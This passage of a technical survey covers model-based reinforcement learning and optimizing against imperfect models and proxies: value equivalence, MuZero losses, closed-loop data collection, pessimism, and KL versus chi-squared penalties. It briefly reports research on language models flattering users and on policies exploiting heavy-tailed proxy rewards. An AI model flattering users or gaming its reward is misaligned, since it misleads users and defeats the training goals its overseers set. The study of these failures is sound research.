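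The guarantee for the resulting policy is much weaker. With γ = 0.99, the bound multiplies the model's error by almost 20,000 even if coverage is perfect. It also contains a coefficient similar to the coverage ratio, computed for the worst sequence of policies. The monopolist's straight line would have had zero value-aware loss, since it was exact at every recorded price.

### When two models are interchangeable

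Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ask when a planner could swap one model for another without noticing any difference. They take a set of policies Π and a set of value functions 𝒱, and call two models value equivalent if both give the same result for

$$(T_\pi v)(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot|s),\,s'}\big[r(s,a)+\gamma v(s')\big]$$

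in every situation, for every π in Π and v in 𝒱. They also prove that maximum likelihood can miss a model that is value equivalent to the real system even when the family contains one, as it did in the corridors.

Fewer models qualify as the sets grow. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) describes a two-step task that can illustrate this. The first step leads to situation A or C with equal probability, whatever the action. In A, going left gives a reward of 1 and going right gives 0, and in C the rewards are reversed. A third situation, B, never occurs, but both actions there would give ½. The table adds one value function at a time and lists the predictions for the first step that remain equivalent to the truth.

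| Policy in the second step | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Predictions still equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | ½ | ½ | ½ | All |
| Left in A, right in C | 1 | ½ | 1 | Any mixture of A and C |
| Always left | 1 | ½ | 0 | Only A and C with equal probability |

A model that always predicts B is as good as the true model for a planner that evaluates only the random policy. If the model has to match all three value functions, only the true model works.

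In a larger system the set shrinks more slowly. With 100 situations and 4 actions, there are 400 combinations of situation and action, each with 99 free probabilities, for a total of 39,600. If the policies cover every action, each new value function reduces the number of free probabilities by at most one per combination. Ten functions remove up to 4,000, and 99 suitable ones remove them all. A function that is a weighted sum of earlier ones adds no new constraint. So if the planner's value functions are all weighted sums of 20 features, a model that correctly predicts the averages of those features is as good as a perfect one for this planner.

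Grimm and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on two small grid tasks and on cartpole, using data from random actions and models of limited capacity. Value-equivalent training led to better policies in every comparison, and its advantage was largest for the most restricted models. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) applies this idea to testing and argues that a world model is accurate only relative to a declared set of policies, value functions and outcomes.

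### MuZero

MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, is the best-known system of this kind. It turns an observation into an internal state, then updates that state for each action in a recorded sequence. Training fits its predicted rewards to the recorded ones, and its predicted values and action probabilities to targets from later play and search. In the original version, the training loss has no term that makes the internal states resemble future boards or screens. Grimm and colleagues interpret this training as approximate value equivalence, with the recorded action sequences as the policies and MuZero's value and policy outputs as the functions. They suggest that the variety of these policies and functions may explain why MuZero did better than earlier systems.

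Jiang studies a simplified version of the loss, which replays recorded actions in the model and compares predicted with actual rewards. In the two-step task, the true model draws A or C at random, regardless of which one actually occurred. Its predicted reward is wrong by 1 half the time, so its average squared error is ½. A model that always predicts B is wrong by ½ every time, so its average squared error is ¼. Even with unlimited data, minimizing this loss would therefore select the wrong model, which values the best policy at ½ instead of 1.

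Deterministic systems avoid this problem, but training in them can take an enormous amount of data. In another of Jiang's examples, a run earns a reward of 1 if its last action is left and 0 if it is right, and earlier actions have no effect. A wrong model keeps a record of all actions and predicts a reward of 100 for going right every time, but its other reward predictions are correct. With 20 steps and random actions, only about one run in a million would expose the error, yet a planner would choose that sequence. Maximum likelihood would quickly reject the model because the model predicts situations that never occur.

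### Losses that favour overconfident models

The preference for B in the two-step task is an instance of a more general flaw. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, call a loss calibrated if minimizing it cannot select a wrong model when the family contains a right one. They prove that the usual sampled versions of Farahmand's iterative loss and of MuZero's loss are not calibrated for stochastic models, which draw the next situation at random. Both losses compare the value of a simulated next situation ŝ with that of the recorded one s′. In the simplest case, the expected loss is

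$$\mathbb{E}\big[(V(\hat s)-V(s'))^2\big]=\big(\mathbb{E}V(\hat s)-\mathbb{E}V(s')\big)^2+\operatorname{Var}V(\hat s)+\operatorname{Var}V(s').$$

The first term is the error that training should minimize, and the last does not depend on the model. The middle term is the model's own variance, so training can lower the loss by making that variance too small.

In the left corridor, where the door is open 80% of the time, a model that predicts an open door with probability q has an expected loss of 0.8 − 0.6q. The correct prediction, 0.8, has a loss of 0.32, but a prediction of 1 has a loss of only 0.20. A planner using the model that predicts 1 would turn down a safe alternative worth 0.9. Averaging over K simulated situations divides the variance term by K but doesn't remove it.

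The proposed correction estimates the variance term from two or more simulated situations and subtracts it. This is practical because the variance comes from the model, which can generate as many samples as needed. In the corridor, the corrected loss is lowest at exactly 0.8. In Jiang's task, the correction lowers the true model's loss from ½ to ¼, which only ties it with the model that predicts B. They tie because random action sequences test average rewards, which both models predict correctly.

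MuZero's loss also trains the value function, which causes a further problem. The loss compares the estimated value of a simulated situation with the return from a different, recorded one. If A were worth 1 and C nothing, this would pull both estimates towards ½, even with a perfect world model. The variance correction does not fix this. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend training the world model with the corrected loss and the value function with an ordinary loss computed on the situation itself.

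In tests on 1,000 small random problems with models of limited capacity, the correction gave the most accurate values except when the dynamics were nearly deterministic. It also beat fitting by KL divergence. On simulated humanoid robots, it clearly improved results with the MuZero-style loss but made less difference with the iterative one. On simulated dogs, the correction had little effect, but stochastic models did better than deterministic ones even though the simulator is deterministic.

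Deterministic models don't have the variance problem, and they can suffice for one step even in a random world. If values vary continuously, some situation, such as a half-open door with value 0.8, has exactly the average value the model must predict. Situation B stands in for A and C in the same way, but it leads to the wrong value once the planner would choose different actions in A and C.

### When the value function is wrong

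Value-aware training uses a value function that is learned, often from the same limited data. Voelcker, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trace two failures to this learned function. First, its estimates are meaningless in situations far from the data, but a model can reach a low loss by predicting such a situation if its estimated value happens to match that of the real one. Second, when the value function changes, the values no longer match, and training may get stuck or diverge.

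Their remedy keeps predictions close to the recorded next situation and uses the value function only to decide which errors matter most. It approximates the value function near that situation by its slope, which leads to the loss

$$\sum_i\sum_j\left(\frac{\partial V}{\partial s_j}(s_i')\right)^2\big(\hat s_{ij}-s'_{ij}\big)^2,$$

where i runs over the recorded transitions and j over the coordinates of a situation, such as positions and speeds. If the value is 100 times as steep in one coordinate as in another, an error there counts 10,000 times as much. The loss never evaluates V at a predicted situation, and its only minimum is normally at the recorded one.

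On a pendulum task, the plain value-aware loss worked best with linear models but diverged quickly with neural networks, while the weighted loss stayed stable. On standard simulated robots, the weighted loss performed about as well as maximum likelihood when the model was large, and better when the network was small or irrelevant coordinates were added to the state. This fits the theory, since a large enough model can capture the details that matter for decisions without giving up accuracy on the rest.

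The remedy still relies on the slope of the value function, and learned values can be poor. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) measured how often its method's preference between two actions agreed with real outcomes. When the model predicted that one action would end the episode, the preference was right in 95% of pairs. When both next situations continued the episode, the learned value function had to rank them, and it was right in only 55% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding a value signal to the world model's training raised this to 62%.

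### New policies and new rewards

A model trained on one set of values may be useless for another. If the robot's next task were to find red walls, the model that learned only the doors would give both corridors the same chance of having them. Training on more value functions helps, but a set that covers every task requires the full model again.

Even when the rewards stay the same, the model can be inaccurate for a new policy. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) found that MuZero's model evaluated unseen policies poorly, which limits how far planning can improve on the current policy. MuZero partly avoids this problem because its search favours actions to which its learned policy already gives high probability, and the model is more accurate for those actions.

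### Why prediction losses stay in use

Value-aware training provides little information until the value function distinguishes between states. If rewards are rare, early value estimates may be nearly the same everywhere, so almost any model has a low loss. Many newer systems therefore add a prediction loss, based on either the likelihood of the next internal state or its squared error. In the 2025 experiments of Voelcker and colleagues, the iterative loss was stable without this addition but made real progress on the humanoid tasks only with it. Wei and colleagues describe TD-MPC, a system that combines value, reward and state prediction. It substantially outperformed earlier methods on 104 control tasks with a single set of training settings.

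The two losses can conflict. A deterministic model trained on squared error predicts the average next state, and the value of an average differs from the average value unless V is linear. If a robot passes a pillar on the left half the time and on the right the other half, its average position is inside the pillar. Squared error also lacks the guarantees that maximum likelihood provides for a stochastic model. Jiang notes that a small squared error protects a planner only if nearby states have similar values under the model.

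An analyst can also combine prediction and value in one term. *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (2026) notes that its score for probabilistic forecasts could be multiplied by the local slope of the value function. The model would still predict complete situations, but training would give more weight to errors that affect value.

### Other ways to align the model with the planner

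The survey by Wei and colleagues covers 46 papers on objective mismatch, the gap between a model's training loss and the reward it helps to earn. It sorts them into four groups:

- Value equivalence, the largest group, includes the methods above.
- Differentiable planning puts the planner inside the training loop and adjusts the model to improve the final result, as decision-focused learning does for single decisions.
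- Control as inference derives one objective for both model and policy, by treating success as an observed event and inferring what would have led to it.
- Distribution correction gives more weight to recorded transitions that resemble those of the current policy.

Control as inference can produce a deliberately optimistic model, which predicts valuable situations more often than they occur. The objective also penalizes the policy for going where the model differs from reality, which should discourage the policy from exploiting that optimism. In one such method, the value estimates stayed stable throughout training.

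In *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction*, Cai, Yang and colleagues (2026) train language-model agents on targets built from what the agent needs to know before it acts. They gather the relevant evidence from many recorded runs. This training worked better than training the agent to predict its next observation.

No group of methods is best in every setting. In one comparison on simulated robots, a distribution-correction method did significantly better than the slope-weighted loss in all but one environment. The method adjusts its weights as the policy changes, so it addresses thin coverage more directly than a value-aware loss does, though it still has the usual limits of reweighting.

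## Collecting data where the optimizer goes

Reweighting can only use situations already in the records. If optimization leads to situations the records hardly cover, the most direct remedy is to collect data there. This turns a single decision into a loop: fit a model, optimize over it, carry out the chosen action, record the outcome, and fit again.

The monopolist who had only charged prices between 4 and 6 would learn a lot from one round. The fitted line recommends a price of 10, and nobody buys. Suppose the next fit gives this result as much weight as all the earlier sales combined, with their prices spread evenly between 4 and 6. The new line is nearly three times as steep and recommends a price of about 5, which brings in about 375 instead of nothing.

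### Identification for control

Control engineers ran into this problem early. Until the late 1980s, they usually estimated a model of a machine or plant first and then designed a controller as if the model were exact. Gevers's *Identification for Control* reviews the work that joined the two steps in the 1990s, and shows the reason for joining them with a small example. In one reading, the true system is a leaking tank and the model is a tank without a leak. Under a constant inflow, the real tank settles at a fixed level while the modelled one fills forever, so the model looks badly wrong. But if a controller sets the inflow to K times the gap between the desired and actual levels, the real tank approaches its final level at a rate of K + 1 and the modelled one at a rate of K. With K = 100, the two are almost indistinguishable.

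Whether a model is good enough therefore depends on the controller, but the controller is designed from the model. Engineers responded by alternating between fitting the model and designing the controller, and they learned to collect data under conditions close to those the new controller would create. They usually did this by experimenting in closed loop, with a controller running, instead of in open loop, with inputs fixed in advance. According to Gevers, industry adopted the idea quickly, partly because process engineers had never liked switching their controllers off for an experiment.

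Hjalmarsson, Gevers and De Bruyne (1996), in *For Model-based Control Design, Closed-loop Identification Gives Better Performance*, proved that a version of this advice works. They compared two experiments with the same number of observations. The first collects all of them in open loop. The second uses some of them to fit a preliminary model, computes a controller from it, and collects the rest with that controller running. With enough data, the second leads to a better final controller. For two common design criteria, the best controller to run during the experiment is the ideal one, which nobody knows beforehand, so the preliminary controller serves as a substitute.

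Their proof assumes that the model family contains the true system, so noise is the only source of error. They describe most of the arguments then available for misspecified families as heuristic and supported by simulations. Gevers also warns that alternating between models and controllers may not converge to a stable system.

### Half exploration, half the current policy

The iterative method that Ross and Bagnell proposed in 2012 comes with a guarantee for misspecified families. It needs an exploration distribution d, a fixed source of situations and actions such as an expert's demonstrations, and an initial model. Each round has four steps:

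1. Compute the best policy under the current model.
2. Collect new observations. For each one, toss a coin. On heads, draw a situation and action from d and record what follows. On tails, run the current policy in the real system, stop after a random number of steps, and record the last step.
3. Add these observations to those from all earlier rounds.
4. Refit the model to the whole collection.

After the last round, the user keeps whichever policy did best in the real system. Ross and Bagnell prove that its expected total cost satisfies

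$$J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi')+\bar\epsilon_{\text{opt}}+c(\pi')\,H\,\bar\epsilon$$

for any rival policy π′. The symbols are those of their batch bound, except that the planner's shortfall and the prediction error are now averages over the rounds. In each round, the prediction error is that of the current model on the mixture of exploration data and data from the current policy.

The batch bound multiplied the error by the average of two coverage ratios, c(π̂) for the learned policy and c(π′) for the rival. Only c(π′) remains. To see why, let e_d be a model's error on the exploration data and e_π its error on data from the current policy. The error that matters for the current policy is e_π itself, so it needs no coverage ratio. The error that matters for the rival is at most c(π′) times e_d. The regret from both is at most

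$$\frac H2\big(e_\pi+c(\pi')\,e_d\big)\;\le\;c(\pi')\,H\,\frac{e_\pi+e_d}{2},$$

because a coverage ratio is never below 1. The last fraction is the error on the half-and-half mixture. The ratio c(π′) stays, as it must for any method.

The average error $\bar\epsilon$ depends on how well the family can fit. Measured in KL divergence, it is at most the divergence of the best single model on the data from all rounds combined, plus a gap that arises because the learner must choose each round's model before seeing that round's data. No-regret online learning algorithms shrink this gap toward zero, typically in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds. They exist for many families with convex losses, including linear models, but the losses of neural networks are generally not convex.

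As a result, if the planner works well and the exploration data cover a good policy, after enough rounds either the method has found a good policy or no model in the family has a low error on the combined data. If no model fits, the analyst knows that the family is at fault and needs replacing, which the analyst would not learn from batch learning.

However, "low" is a demanding standard because the bound still contains the factor H. Even with perfect coverage, the bound is informative only when the divergence is as tiny as the batch bound requires. If the policy is bad, we can therefore conclude only that no model in the family fits this precisely, which may be true of every family an analyst would consider.

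The two-route example shows how the method can help when no model in the family is correct. Model A wrongly gives R a 90% success rate, but it fits the original records best, so the optimizer sends everyone along R. Half of the next round's data then come from R. Averaged over all of that round's data, A's divergence is 0.88 nats and B's is only 0.01, so refitting selects B and the optimizer sends everyone back to C.

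As trips on C accumulate, R's share of the data shrinks again. After about 46 rounds that share is so small that A fits better, and the policy sends one more round of travellers along R. This repeats, so about one round in 46 uses the wrong route. The average regret is 0.011, compared with 0.5 for the original fit. Someone who keeps the best policy instead of the latest has no regret. The bound for a rival that always takes C falls from 0.80 to 0.21. It is still loose, but it no longer contains the factor of 1,000 for R.

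### The helicopter experiments

Ross and Bagnell compared this method with Batch on a simulated helicopter with a 21-dimensional state and four control inputs. For hovering, they fitted a linear model and collected 100 observations per round, for 50 rounds without a control delay and 100 rounds with one. The delay makes the model family clearly wrong, because the next state then depends on an earlier command that is not among the model's inputs. The iterative method outperformed Batch and found a good policy sooner with every source of exploration data.

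It eventually outperformed the expert controller as well. That controller was based on a linear approximation of the true dynamics around the hover position. Strong random forces kept pushing the helicopter away from this position, to states where the approximation was poor. The learned model was also linear, but it was fitted to the states that the learned policy visited.

An older method by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng used expert demonstrations in the first round and only its own flights after that. It improved at first and then levelled off, which Ross and Bagnell attribute to the missing exploration data. The same happened in a harder manoeuvre, where the helicopter circles a vertical axis with its nose pointing inwards. The iterative method again did well there with all three exploration sources, using 500 observations in each of 100 rounds.

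### When refitting on one's own data isn't enough

Overestimates tend to get corrected in the loop because the optimizer chooses the overestimated options and collects data that reveal the error. Underestimates tend to persist. If a route succeeds 80% of the time but the model gives it 40%, nobody takes it, so no data are collected that would reveal the error. This can happen even when the model family contains the truth, in which case a few experimental trips would fix the problem. If the family is misspecified, experiments may not be enough.

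Esponda and Pouzo study what happens when people keep refitting a wrong model to the results of their own actions. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, every action a person takes is optimal given their belief, and that belief puts probability only on the KL-closest models, where the divergence for each action is weighted by how often the person takes it. Esponda and Pouzo prove that at least one such equilibrium exists when the number of actions is finite. Behaviour may never settle down, but they prove that if it does, it settles on such an equilibrium, provided that small random influences on payoffs smooth out the choices.

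One of their examples is a monopolist who can charge only 2 or 10. Average demand is 34 at the low price and 2 at the high price, so revenue is 68 or 20 and the low price is clearly better. The monopolist believes that demand follows a line a − bp, where p is the price, a lies between 33 and 40, and b lies between 3 and 3.5. The true values, a = 42 and b = 4, are outside these ranges. The best-fitting line depends on how often the monopolist charges each price:

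| Periods at price 2 | Best-fitting line | Predicted revenue at 2 | Predicted revenue at 10 | Better price under the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 40 − 3p | 68 | 100 | 10 |
| 35 in 36 | 40 − 3.33p | 66.7 | 66.7 | Either |
| 3 in 4 | 40 − 3.5p | 66 | 50 | 2 |
| None | 35 − 3.3p (one of several) | 56.8 | 20 | 2 |

Neither price is an equilibrium on its own. If the monopolist always charges 2, the best-fitting line is exactly right at 2 but predicts a higher profit at 10. If the monopolist always charges 10, every line that fits predicts a higher profit at 2. The only equilibrium is to charge 2 in 35 periods out of 36 and 10 in the other. The monopolist keeps expecting to sell 6.7 units at the high price, even though it sells about 2 each time.

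Comparing predictions with results separately for each price would reveal the mistake at once, but checking total revenue would not. Actual revenue averages 66.7 over all periods, exactly as the line predicts, because the small underestimate at a price of 2 occurs 35 times as often as the large overestimate at a price of 10.

Exploration changes the weights in the fit. If the monopolist charges 10 in a quarter of all periods, the best-fitting line is 40 − 3.5p, which is still wrong but favours the low price. Any share above 1 in 36 makes the best-fitting line favour the low price. However, exploring costs 48 each time, so a share just above 1 in 36 costs as much as the equilibrium's own mistakes. The monopolist gains once it stops both exploring and refitting and charges 2 from then on. If it kept refitting without exploring, the mistakes would return.

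In another of their examples, an instructor praises good performances and criticizes bad ones. Performances are independent, so a bad one is usually followed by a better one whatever the instructor does. The instructor assumes that performance would stay the same without feedback, and therefore credits criticism with the improvement after a bad performance, blames praise for the decline after a good one, and becomes too critical. More data of the same kind only reinforce these mistaken beliefs. If the instructor assigned praise and criticism at random for a while, the estimated effects of both would go to zero, which is correct, even though the instructor's model still ignores the return to the average.

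A wrong model can also lead to good decisions when it is fit to the data those decisions generate. Esponda and Pouzo describe a worker who pays a progressive tax but believes the tax rate on each extra unit of income is constant. Random variation in income lets the worker estimate that rate correctly around the current level of effort. Only this rate matters for whether to work a little more, so the worker chooses the best level of effort. A worker who instead mistakes the average tax rate for the rate on extra income works too much.

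Xu and colleagues apply a broader version of the concept, which also covers behaviour that never settles, to language models trained on human feedback. This version starts with all possible actions and repeatedly removes those that no belief learned from the remaining actions could justify. In their analysis, a system that can't distinguish approval from accuracy may settle on flattering its users or keep alternating between flattery and honesty. Changing the beliefs such a system can form may help more than changing its rewards.

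### Training world models on the planner's own trajectories

*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Parthasarathy, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) tests two ways of retraining a world model for its planner. Both start from DINO-WM and use a planner that improves a sequence of actions by gradient descent. Such a planner is much faster than the random search of the cross-entropy method (CEM), but it had previously performed worse.

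Their online method follows the loop. It takes the start and end of a recorded run, uses the planner to find actions that lead from one to the other under the model, and carries out these actions in a simulator. It then trains the model on the states the simulator produces. As written, the algorithm uses only the new runs in this step, without the equal share of exploration data that Ross and Bagnell's guarantee requires.

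The adversarial method needs no simulator. It makes small changes to the recorded states and actions, chosen to increase the model's prediction error as much as possible, and trains the model to predict the original next state anyway:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta_z,\,\delta_a}\big\|f_\theta(z_t+\delta_z,\,a_t+\delta_a)-z_{t+1}\big\|^2\Big].$$

Here z_t is the embedding of the camera image at step t, a_t is the action, f_θ is the world model, and the changes δ_z and δ_a have a fixed maximum size.

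The table shows the results on 50 test problems per task when the planner could replan after each action. The first four rows give success rates in percent. The last two give a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the final arrangement of material matches the goal.

| Task | Original model, gradient planner | After online training | After adversarial training | Original model, CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
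| PushT | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| PointMaze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Reacher | 42 | – | 76 | 66 |
| Granular | 74 | – | 79 | 80 |
| Rope | 18 | – | 39 | 39 |

Adversarial training helped on all six tasks. With it, the gradient planner did about as well as CEM with the original model, or better, on PushT, PointMaze and Wall, in roughly a tenth of the time. Online training helped only on PointMaze. Even there, it lowered success when the planner had to commit to a single plan, from 24% to 14% for the gradient planner and from 90% to 62% for CEM.

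Before online training on PushT, the model's predictions were worse on the planner's trajectories than on the experts'. The new data corrected this, as intended, but surprisingly, success stayed at 76%. Parthasarathy and colleagues had suspected from the start that gradient descent also gets stuck because the predicted cost changes so irregularly with the actions. Their plots show that adversarial training smooths this cost. CEM doesn't follow gradients, and with replanning it gained less from adversarial training than gradient descent did: nothing on PushT, 8 points on PointMaze and 12 on Wall.

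The improvement may therefore come more from easier optimization than from better knowledge of unfamiliar situations. Adversarial training adds no observations of the real system. It trains the model to predict that small changes to a recorded step make little difference, which is often true but would be wrong at a sudden drop like the monopolist's.

### The price of each round

In this loop, the decision maker discovers a bad action by taking it. The monopolist loses some sales, but a real helicopter might crash. Ross and Bagnell used a simulator and ended a training flight whenever the helicopter strayed too far from its hover position. Their method also needs many trials, because each observation from the current policy is the last step of a separate run, and with γ = 0.99 such a run takes 100 steps on average. A trial can reveal a rare disaster only by causing it, and if an action causes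 one with a probability of one in a million, even thousands of trials will probably not reveal the risk.

The number of rounds depends on how many actions the model overrates enough for the optimizer to choose them. Take the 1,000 actions from the discussion of Goodhart effects, 10 of which were poorly observed and had errors with a standard deviation of 10. Suppose trying an action reveals its true value. On average, about four of the 10 look better than the best of the well-observed actions. The decision maker would try those four, find them ordinary, and then choose a well-observed action worth about 3.2. If 900 of the actions were poorly observed, this would take about 350 trials. A planner that searches over long sequences of actions has far more candidates than anyone could try, so each refit has to correct many errors at once.

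But a refit can also create new errors, and the optimizer then searches a model that nobody has tested. The adversarial rate is the share of solved problems that a longer search loses again. A low rate before a refit is weak evidence about the model after it, so developers have to measure the rate again each time.

The monopolist whose demand vanishes above a price of 8 would go through many such models. Suppose half of the data in every round come from prices between 4 and 6 and half from the currently recommended price. After nothing sells at 10, the recommended price drops to about 5. As sales accumulate, the failure at 10 counts for less in the fit, the fitted line flattens, and the recommended price slowly rises until it passes 8 and sales stop again. In the long run the recommended price stays around 8 and is slightly above it in about one period in ten. Revenue at the recommended prices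 then averages 434, compared with 420 for the best price on record and 480 for the best possible price.

No straight line can do better on these data, but the data now show where the linear model fails. The best line's divergence has risen from zero to about 79 nats per observation, nearly all of it from the periods when the price was slightly above 8. A monopolist who looked at those periods separately could switch to a model that allows a sudden drop in demand and charge 8 every time.

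## Limiting the search when new data cannot be had

A monopolist who has to print next year's price list today can't try a price of 10 first. When the action must rest on existing records, the remaining protection is to limit what the optimizer may choose. Every such limit has a strength, and setting it well takes knowledge that the records may not contain:

| Limit | What sets its strength | What the decision maker has to know |
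|---|---|---|
| Penalize actions the data cover poorly | The width of an error bound | How wrong the model can be about each action |
| Stay close to a trusted policy | The weight of a penalty | How large the proxy's errors are on the trusted policy's actions, and how far from that policy the good actions lie |
| Stop the search early | The number of steps or candidates | How far the proxy and the goal can diverge |

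### Maximizing a lower bound

Pessimism, in the technical sense, means choosing the action with the best guaranteed value instead of the best predicted value. Suppose that for every action a, the prediction V̂(a) is within b(a) of the true value V(a). The pessimist picks the action â that maximizes V̂(a) − b(a), which is a lower bound on the true value. For any rival action a′,

$$V(\hat a)\;\ge\;\hat V(\hat a)-b(\hat a)\;\ge\;\hat V(a')-b(a')\;\ge\;V(a')-2b(a').$$

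The regret against the rival is therefore at most 2b(a′). Without the penalty, the limit would be b(â) + b(a′), and a strong search tends to pick an â with a large b(â). Pessimism removes the b(â) term by avoiding policies the data cover poorly, whereas Ross and Bagnell's iterative method removed the corresponding term by collecting data from the learned policy.

In the earlier example with 1,000 actions, the errors had a standard deviation of 10 for 10 of the actions and 0.1 for the rest. Bounds of four standard deviations, 40 and 0.4, hold for all the actions at once about 94% of the time. A penalty of 40 almost always rules out the 10 poorly observed actions, and the planner finds an action worth about 3.2.

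*Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (Uehara and Sun, 2021) applies the idea to world models. The method keeps every model that is close to the maximum likelihood fit on the recorded data, scores each policy by its lowest value under any of these models, and picks the policy with the highest score. With enough data, the chosen policy does about as well as any policy the data cover, even if the data miss many others. But the proof assumes that the model family contains the true system.

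A bound that allows only for sampling error can be tight even where the model is badly wrong. Suppose the monopolist has 1,000 observations at prices spread evenly between 4 and 6. The standard error of the predicted demand at a price of 10 is 0.28 units, so four standard errors come to 1.1 units, but the prediction is off by 50 units. The lower bound on revenue peaks at a price of 9.7, so a monopolist who maximizes that bound still sells nothing.

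A valid bound needs an assumption about how the line might be wrong. The monopolist could assume that demand falls short of the line by at most m units for every unit of price above 6. If m is below 2, the recommended price is still above 8. If m is between 2 and 6.7, the recommended price is between 6 and 8 and earns more than any price on record. If m is above 6.7, the monopolist stays at 6 and earns 420. The bound is true only if m is at least 30, because demand just above a price of 8 is 60 units below the line. Sales at prices between 4 and 6 provide no information about m.

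In the two-route example, model A, which overrates route R, fits the records of 1,000 trips about 18 nats better than model B. If the analyst keeps only models within 3 nats of the best fit, this usually excludes B, and the pessimist takes R. Keeping B requires an allowance of about 0.02 nats per trip, which is 20 nats after 1,000 trips and 2,000 after 100,000. With both models in the set, the worst-case success rate is 50% for route C and 10% for R, so the pessimist takes C.

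The allowance for misspecification must therefore grow in proportion to the amount of data, while the allowance for sampling error barely grows. *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a bound of this form for a learner that explores. The bound's squared width is a logarithmic term plus a term proportional to the number of observations times ζ², where ζ is the size of the misspecification. *Online Sub-Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2021) widens its bounds for the same reason, and some error remains however much data is collected. In both papers, the analyst has to supply ζ.

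### Why a KL penalty can fail

Developers of language models usually keep the new policy π close to a trusted one, π₀, which is typically the model before training on the reward. They maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where r̂ is the proxy reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the divergence is between two policies.

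The penalty depends on the logarithm of how much more likely an outcome becomes, so it does little to stop the search from making rare outcomes much more likely. Raising an outcome's probability from one in a million to 1% adds only 0.08 nats to the penalty. If the proxy overrates that outcome by 10,000, the average proxy reward rises by 100 with no progress toward the goal. If the proxy's errors were instead normally distributed with the same standard deviation of 10, a shift of 0.08 nats could raise the average error by at most 4.

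Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove how general the problem is. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under π₀, then some policy achieves an average proxy reward as high as one likes with a KL divergence as small as one likes. To construct it, raise the probability of a reward above t to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average. The cost is roughly

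$$\frac ct\,\log\frac{1}{P(\hat r>t)},$$

which goes to zero as t grows, because the tail is heavier than any exponential. If the true utility is light-tailed, such a policy ends up no better than π₀, however high its proxy reward.

With light tails, by contrast, a small divergence allows only a small gain in the proxy. If the errors are also independent of the true utility, and that utility has no upper bound, weakening the penalty raises the true utility without limit. Whether the tails are light or heavy matters in the same way for simple selection above a threshold.

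Selecting for extreme scores can fail to raise true utility if the error depends on utility, even when the error averages zero at every level of utility. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples of this, true utility is normally distributed and errors occur only when it is within one standard deviation of its mean. Because those errors have wide tails, almost all of the highest scores belong to outcomes in that range, and extreme selection brings average utility back to what it was without selection.

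Kwa and colleagues also tested two reward models of the time, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores on samples of 16,000 to 30,000 texts looked mostly normal, with one ambiguous case. Samples of this size would usually miss a one-in-a-million text, so the researchers also searched directly for token sequences with high scores. The best sequence they found scored 2.2, while the average was 0.3. Producing it 1% of the time would raise the average score by about 0.02, but the sequence was so improbable that this would require a KL divergence of 13 nats.

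This is good evidence that catastrophic exploits with a small KL penalty were not easy to find in those models, although the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts. The result doesn't explain why gold scores fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors there depended on the true utility, in which case a KL penalty may not prevent the fall even with light tails. Capping the proxy reward removes heavy tails, but it can also remove differences that matter. For example, if a trading system's rewards are capped, a large loss and a huge one can receive the same reward, so the system would have no incentive to avoid the huge one.

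### A penalty that tracks the error

The chi-squared divergence charges for the probability ratio itself:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\right]-1.$$

The penalty for the shift from one in a million to 1% is now about 100 instead of 0.08. This larger penalty is sensible because, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the proxy's average error under π is at most √(Cε²), where ε² is the proxy's mean squared error on the trusted policy's actions and C is 1 + χ², an average version of the coverage ratio. In the example, ε² is 100 and C is about 101, so the limit is about 100.5, and the actual average error is 100.

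The limit also turns the penalty into a form of pessimism. Since √(Cε²) is never more than βC + ε²/(4β), the true value of any policy satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r]-\beta\,C-\frac{\epsilon^2}{4\beta},$$

where r is the true reward. The last term is the same for every policy, so maximizing the proxy reward minus a chi-squared penalty means maximizing a lower bound.

Suppose two ordinary answers are equally likely under π₀ and are worth 0 and 10. A third answer has a probability of one in a million and is worth 0, but the proxy scores it at 10,000. With a chi-squared penalty of weight 2.5, the best policy gives the third answer 0.2% of the time and the answer worth 10 99.8% of the time. A KL penalty needs a weight of about 1,300 to hold the third answer to 0.2%. At that weight, the policy stays so close to π₀ on the ordinary answers that it gives the better one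 only half the time.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, build this penalty into a method that trains a language model directly on comparisons between answers. The standard method equates the reward, up to a constant, with β log z, where z is the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one. Their method replaces log z with z + log z, which changes one line of code. They prove that the number of comparisons needed to match a rival policy then depends on how well the data cover that policy, not on how well they cover other policies. They also construct problems in which no strength of KL penalty achieves this guarantee.

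The proof again assumes a correct family, and the best β depends on the rival's coverage, C. Huang and colleagues know of no way to choose β from the data. Setting β in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, does not require knowing C, but the regret bound then grows with C instead of √C. When C is 100, the bound is ten times larger.

### Drawing more answers without picking the worst errors

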